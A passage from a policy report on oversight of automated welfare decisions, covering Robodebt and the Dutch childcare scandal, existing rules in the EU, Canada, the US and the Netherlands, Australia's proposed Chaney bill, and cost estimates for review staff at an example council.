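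Pressure to save money also explains which checks were dropped. Asking employers for pay records took staff time and reduced the debts. Michigan's agency, which owed the federal government billions, likewise automated its fraud findings, and Toeslagen had to recoup €25 million a year. But nearly every public body is short of money, and most don't raise hundreds of thousands of false debts. Amsterdam, for example, cancelled its model even though it had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

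The Dutch debts were so large because the law was harsh. Better-trained officials who followed the all-or-nothing approach would still have demanded repayment of a full year's benefit over a small error, and for years the courts would have agreed. Australia's aged care rules have a similar effect, because an assessor who knows a result is wrong has no legal power to change it.

#### Dishonesty and its innocent rival

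Two years before the Royal Commission reported, Whiteford thought Robodebt might count as "policy malfeasance", because the government seemed to know by 2017 that it was unlawful. The anti-corruption commission has since found that two officials deliberately misled others. Establishing this took an inquiry in which the government handed over more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's preface. Few other failures have had an inquiry on that scale, so the absence of similar findings elsewhere is weak evidence that no similar misconduct occurred.

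*Overlooking the obvious?* (Van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) offers a more innocent explanation for why agencies ignore warnings. Officials take their organisation's goals for granted, specialised units each see part of a problem, and bad news weakens as it moves up the hierarchy. In the Dutch childcare case, junior officials had long noticed the harm. The paper uses two Dutch cases to illustrate its theory, not to test it. The theory fits Australia's unlawful payment cancellations well, because the lawyers and the policy staff each assumed the other group understood the problem. It fits Robodebt less well, because the legal warning reached deputy secretaries and a minister.

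A shortage of skill was probably the main cause of the failures in Idaho and Arkansas. It was secondary in the two largest scandals, where more staff with the same powers would have changed little. A useful minimum therefore has to specify how many checkers there are, what they may do, and who must answer them.

### What existing rules demand

Several governments already set minimum duties for automated decisions. Some of these duties would reveal that an agency lacks the staff to check its system, but the agency could meet others by filling in a form.

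The European Union's AI Act has the most direct wording on oversight staff. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and send the regulator the results. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk benefit systems are now planned to apply from December 2027.

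Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. An official answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score places it in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. From the second level upwards, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. The questionnaire is the weak point because the department fills it in itself. Enough favourable answers about safeguards reduce the impact score by 15 per cent, which can move a system down a level.

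Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a route of appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, but has to give written reasons and report the waiver.

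Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch government's human rights assessment for algorithms in 2021, and the government has since updated it. It is a guided discussion in which lawyers, data specialists, managers and others answer questions about the purpose, the data and the use of the results, then decide whether any interference with people's rights is justified. The assessment works well for bringing the right people together, but it does not oblige them to act on their conclusions.

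| Rule | Tests real capacity | Mostly paperwork | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competent overseers with authority and support; duty to suspend | Rights assessment on a standard form | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Canadian directive | Expert review; a human decision at the top two levels | The department's scoring of its own system | Provinces and cities |
| US memorandum | Testing before use; duty to discontinue | Impact assessment, if nobody checks it | States and cities |
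| Dutch rights assessment | Several disciplines have to answer together | The written record, if nobody acts on it | No duty to stop |

The American memorandum would not have covered the systems in Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas, because state agencies ran them. The EU's Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Canada's directive does cover rule-based software. Its requirement for early legal advice is the one most likely to have helped, because Human Services drew up Robodebt without asking its own lawyers.

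None of the four rules sets a number of hours for review. The EU's requirement for "support" comes closest, but a manager could claim to meet it with a training video.

The rules also differ on who should carry the burden. The UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a risk. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. For a faulty model that is usually the vendor, but if a council gives its reviewers five minutes per case, the council is responsible for that decision.

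### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation: a consistent legal framework (17.1) and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (17.2). The government accepted both in 2023. In July 2026, iTnews reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety.

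Parliament has meanwhile allowed more automation. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support, passed in August 2026. The bill lets computers make "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that involve discretion or judgement. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the bill also removed many of the protections that apply when a person decides.

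Some piecemeal safeguards exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises departments on drafting bills, says provisions on automation should include transparency and safeguards. It recommends that the law treat a computer's decision as that of a nominated person, usually a minister or a department's head. This settles who is legally responsible, but a minister will not read the thousands of decisions made in their name, so someone more junior has to know how the system works.

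HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) adds that the government supports a right to ask for meaningful information about significant automated decisions, and a duty to assess privacy before high-risk activities. Both are left to a later round of privacy reform.

#### The Chaney bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that it would implement both recommendations across federal departments and agencies. A summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which a machine wrote, lists the main parts:

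- a ban on unlawful automation and, with exceptions, on automating discretionary judgements
- a risk assessment before an agency automates significant decisions
- notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected
- a human override for high-risk systems
- a public register, with audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman

The audits are the most valuable part. Robodebt was already unlawful, so another law against unlawful automation would have added little. But an auditor with a duty to examine the system could have asked for the legal advice in the first year. The override would also go further than the government's concession on aged care, which Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) criticises for covering only results that are "clearly incorrect".

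Chaney says that more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed are uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. She consulted just over 760 people in her own electorate, so this is poor evidence of national opinion, but the case for the bill doesn't really depend on it.

The bill will probably not pass in its present form. OPAX lists five other bills by the bill's sponsor, four of which have dropped off parliament's list of business, and Labor controls the lower house. OPAX lists this bill as before parliament, but the entry is dated 7 September, the day she introduced it. The bill is more likely to matter as a draft that the Attorney-General can borrow from. Even if it passed, it would not cover local councils.

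### A minimum by level of harm

The table below is a synthesis that no law or study prescribes in full, and the levels are a matter of judgement. Harm is low if the system can't reduce anybody's money or care, as with software that sorts post. It is medium if the system selects people for checks while their payments continue, and high if it can stop a payment, raise a debt, issue a fraud allegation or set the amount of someone's care.

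| Requirement | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A team manager | A senior official who can explain the system | The same, with no savings target that depends on it | Office of Parliamentary Counsel; Royal Commission |
| Legal sign-off | A note of the legal power | A written opinion on each step | The same, from a lawyer outside the project, repeated when the law changes | Canadian directive; Commonwealth Ombudsman |
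| Test evidence | Saved cases with known answers | False flags measured by group | The same, plus a shadow run | US memorandum; the Rotterdam and Amsterdam trials |
| Reviewer hours | Occasional spot checks | Time to read the file and contact the person | The same, before anyone loses money | EU AI Act; Dutch Data Protection Authority |
| Override | Staff can correct mistakes | Any reviewer, with a short reason | The same, before the decision takes effect | Commonwealth Ombudsman; UTS |
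| Appeal | A person who answers complaints | Review by a different official | Merits review, with access to the data and the rule | Idaho court ruling |
| Monitoring | Rerun saved cases after changes | A yearly random recheck | The same, plus every severe outcome if there are few enough | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| Power to stop | The owner | The owner, at limits set in advance | The owner or an official outside the project | US memorandum; Royal Commission |

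The case for requiring legal sign-off and an outside body with power to stop the system is strong, because Robodebt shows in detail what happened without them. The evidence for the row on reviewer hours is weaker. Experiments show that people often fail to correct a machine's errors, but no study establishes how many minutes a benefits official needs to review a case, so a council should time its own staff on cases with known answers.

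Public bodies should meet every part of the minimum for high-harm systems. An official who has no time to read the file can make little use of the power to override a decision, and a monitoring team that finds an error needs someone who will act on it.

### What the minimum costs the example council

The example council's fraud tool flags people while their payments continue, so it counts as medium harm. The costs below use a rate of €50 an hour, based on each post costing €70,000 a year for 1,400 working hours.

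| Task | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 4,000 flags | 3,000 | €150,000 |
| Deciding 200 appeals | 600 | €30,000 |
| Rechecking 500 files | 375 | €18,750 |
| Total each year | 3,975 | €198,750 |
| Testing, in the first year only | 1,050 | €52,500 |
| Total in the first year | 5,025 | €251,250 |

The council needs about 3.6 full-time officials in the first year and 2.8 after that, when the cost is roughly €199,000 a year. The estimate excludes the vendor's fee, legal advice and the algorithm register. Including office overheads would bring the total hourly rate to €60 and the yearly cost to €238,500.

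If the council recovers €600 from each genuine error, the tool's 560 true flags bring in €336,000 a year, which leaves about €137,000 after oversight. But if only 1 per cent of claims are wrong instead of 2, the tool finds 280 errors worth €168,000, and the council loses about €31,000 a year before paying the vendor. The council breaks even at 332 errors, or 398 once overheads are included. A council should therefore have officials check a random sample of claims to estimate its error rate before it buys a tool.

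A manager who sees the loss might cut the review to five minutes a flag and save €133,000 a year. On the earlier assumptions, officials would then confirm 2,752 false flags. If the council demanded €600 from each of those people, it would record an extra €1.65 million that nobody owed, and its recorded recoveries would be almost six times the true figure. The worst version of the system would therefore look the best financially, which is roughly how Robodebt's promised savings could look plausible.

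To avoid this, the council should count recoveries as savings only after the random recheck has shown what share of confirmed errors are real. If the tool's savings don't cover the cost of proper review, the tool isn't worth having.

### Options for bodies that fall short

Oversight is harder for small councils because some of the work barely shrinks with the caseload. To measure false flags in four groups, a council with 10,000 claims must check nearly as many files as one with 40,000. The table compares a 10,000-claim council working alone with one that shares its testing and rechecks equally with three others of the same size.

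| | Alone | Sharing with three others |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,000 flags | 750 hours | 750 hours |
| Deciding 50 appeals | 150 hours | 150 hours |
| Rechecking files | 375 hours | 94 hours |
| First-year testing | 1,050 hours | 263 hours |
| First-year total | 2,325 hours | 1,257 hours |
| First-year cost | €116,250 | €62,850 |
| Recovered from 140 errors | €84,000 | €84,000 |

Sharing turns a first-year loss of about €32,000 into a gain of about €21,000. Sharing works only if the councils use the same version of the tool on similar data and similar claimants. Each council would contribute only 125 files to the yearly recheck, so a fault in one council's data could easily go unnoticed.

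A central body could test a product once for the whole country. This suits rule-based calculators, because benefits law is usually the same everywhere and one set of test cases can serve every council. A learned risk score is harder to test centrally, since its error rate depends on who lives in the area. Central testing also wouldn't reduce the time spent on review, which someone with authority over the claim has to do. In the example council, review takes three-quarters of the yearly oversight hours.

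Flagging fewer claims reduces that larger cost. If the example council can afford only one reviewer, it can have the tool flag only the 1,867 highest-scoring claims instead of 4,000. Even if the highest scores were no more accurate than the rest, those claims would include about 261 genuine errors, worth €157,000. Oversight would cost about €119,000, including appeals and rechecks. Any tool worth buying should find more errors than this, because its highest scores should be its most accurate.

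A council can also choose a less dangerous purpose for automation. In *Robodebt*, a commentary on the scheme, Moynihan gives the example of automatic Medicaid renewals, which keep people insured without making them fill in forms. If such a system fails to renew someone, staff can use the ordinary application instead, as long as nobody treats the failure as a refusal.

The last option is not to deploy the tool. The example council would then lose at most the €137,000 a year that the tool would have brought in after oversight costs, minus the vendor's fee. That loss is real but bearable for a council that pays benefits on 40,000 claims, and it is far smaller than the cost of repairing thousands of wrongful debts.

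### Objections to a minimum

Small bodies will object that the rule shuts them out of tools that richer ones can afford, and the figures above partly support them, at least for councils that work alone. But the costly requirements apply only where a system can harm people, so a small council could still automate reminders or renewals cheaply. A resident of a small town has as much to lose from a false accusation of fraud as a resident of a city. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper, similarly proposes a mandatory framework with minimal, risk-based requirements. If national governments want small councils to use riskier tools, they can pay for the shared testers.

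The random recheck should cover manual decisions as well as automated ones, so that the results can be compared. People make mistakes too. UTS concedes that humans aren't always better than machines, and Amsterdam found bias in its own caseworkers. If the minimum applied only to software, it could push a council back to a worse manual process that nobody measured. Rechecking manual decisions would take the same 375 hours a year. Nobody demands a shadow run before an official starts work, but software still deserves stricter testing before launch because a wrong rule affects everybody at once, not just the cases one official handles.

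Box-ticking is the objection with the most evidence behind it. Dutch officials treated the algorithm register partly as a form to complete, and Australian quality checkers approved unlawful cancellations because the decisions matched out-of-date guidance. A longer list of duties could simply produce more documents. An auditor can make this harder by asking for things that are difficult to fake:

- the reviewers' timesheets and the number of flags they rejected
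- the results of planted cases with known answers
- the date when the body last practised stopping the system, and how long that took
- the last three appeals it lost, with what it changed afterwards

Even these measures would not stop officials determined to deceive. Robodebt officials kept the Ombudsman's investigators from seeing the instructions behind a legal opinion. Direct access to the files would have made that harder, which is a reason to give auditors that access by law rather than have them rely on what an agency chooses to send.

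### Calls for a pause

Some critics think no minimum is enough. The Dutch trade union FNV and a civil rights group asked Rotterdam in 2021 to stop profiling welfare recipients altogether. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues recount that an Australian Senate committee called in 2017 for the government to suspend Robodebt until it had resolved the scheme's basic problems. The government continued the scheme for more than two years. Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's organisation COTA Australia, told The Medical Republic in 2026 that government should not use automated systems for important decisions today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

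Australia accepted a recommendation for a framework in 2023 but still had none when it automated aged care classifications in 2025. An agency has little reason to hurry once it is using a system, but a strong reason if it can't start until it meets the minimum.

Pausing all automation would nevertheless do a lot of damage. Most of these systems are simple calculators that pay people on time, and an office that switched them off would have to work out thousands of payments by hand. Few researchers who study these failures ask for a complete pause. Tapani Rinta-Kahila told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that schemes of this kind are "inherently problematic", but that he was not against using algorithms in welfare as long as people supervise them and can intervene. Moynihan also rejects the idea that all automation is bad, but warns against using it on a large scale before anyone has shown that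 it works.

A pause limited to high-harm systems avoids most of this damage. A public body could not start a new one until it met the minimum. For existing ones, it would have a fixed period to comply, perhaps the year that American agencies had. If it missed the deadline, it would have to stop the steps that penalise people, but it could keep running the parts that calculate and pay ordinary benefits. Where a law requires an agency to impose a penalty, as with Australia's payment cancellations, parliament would have to write the pause into the law.
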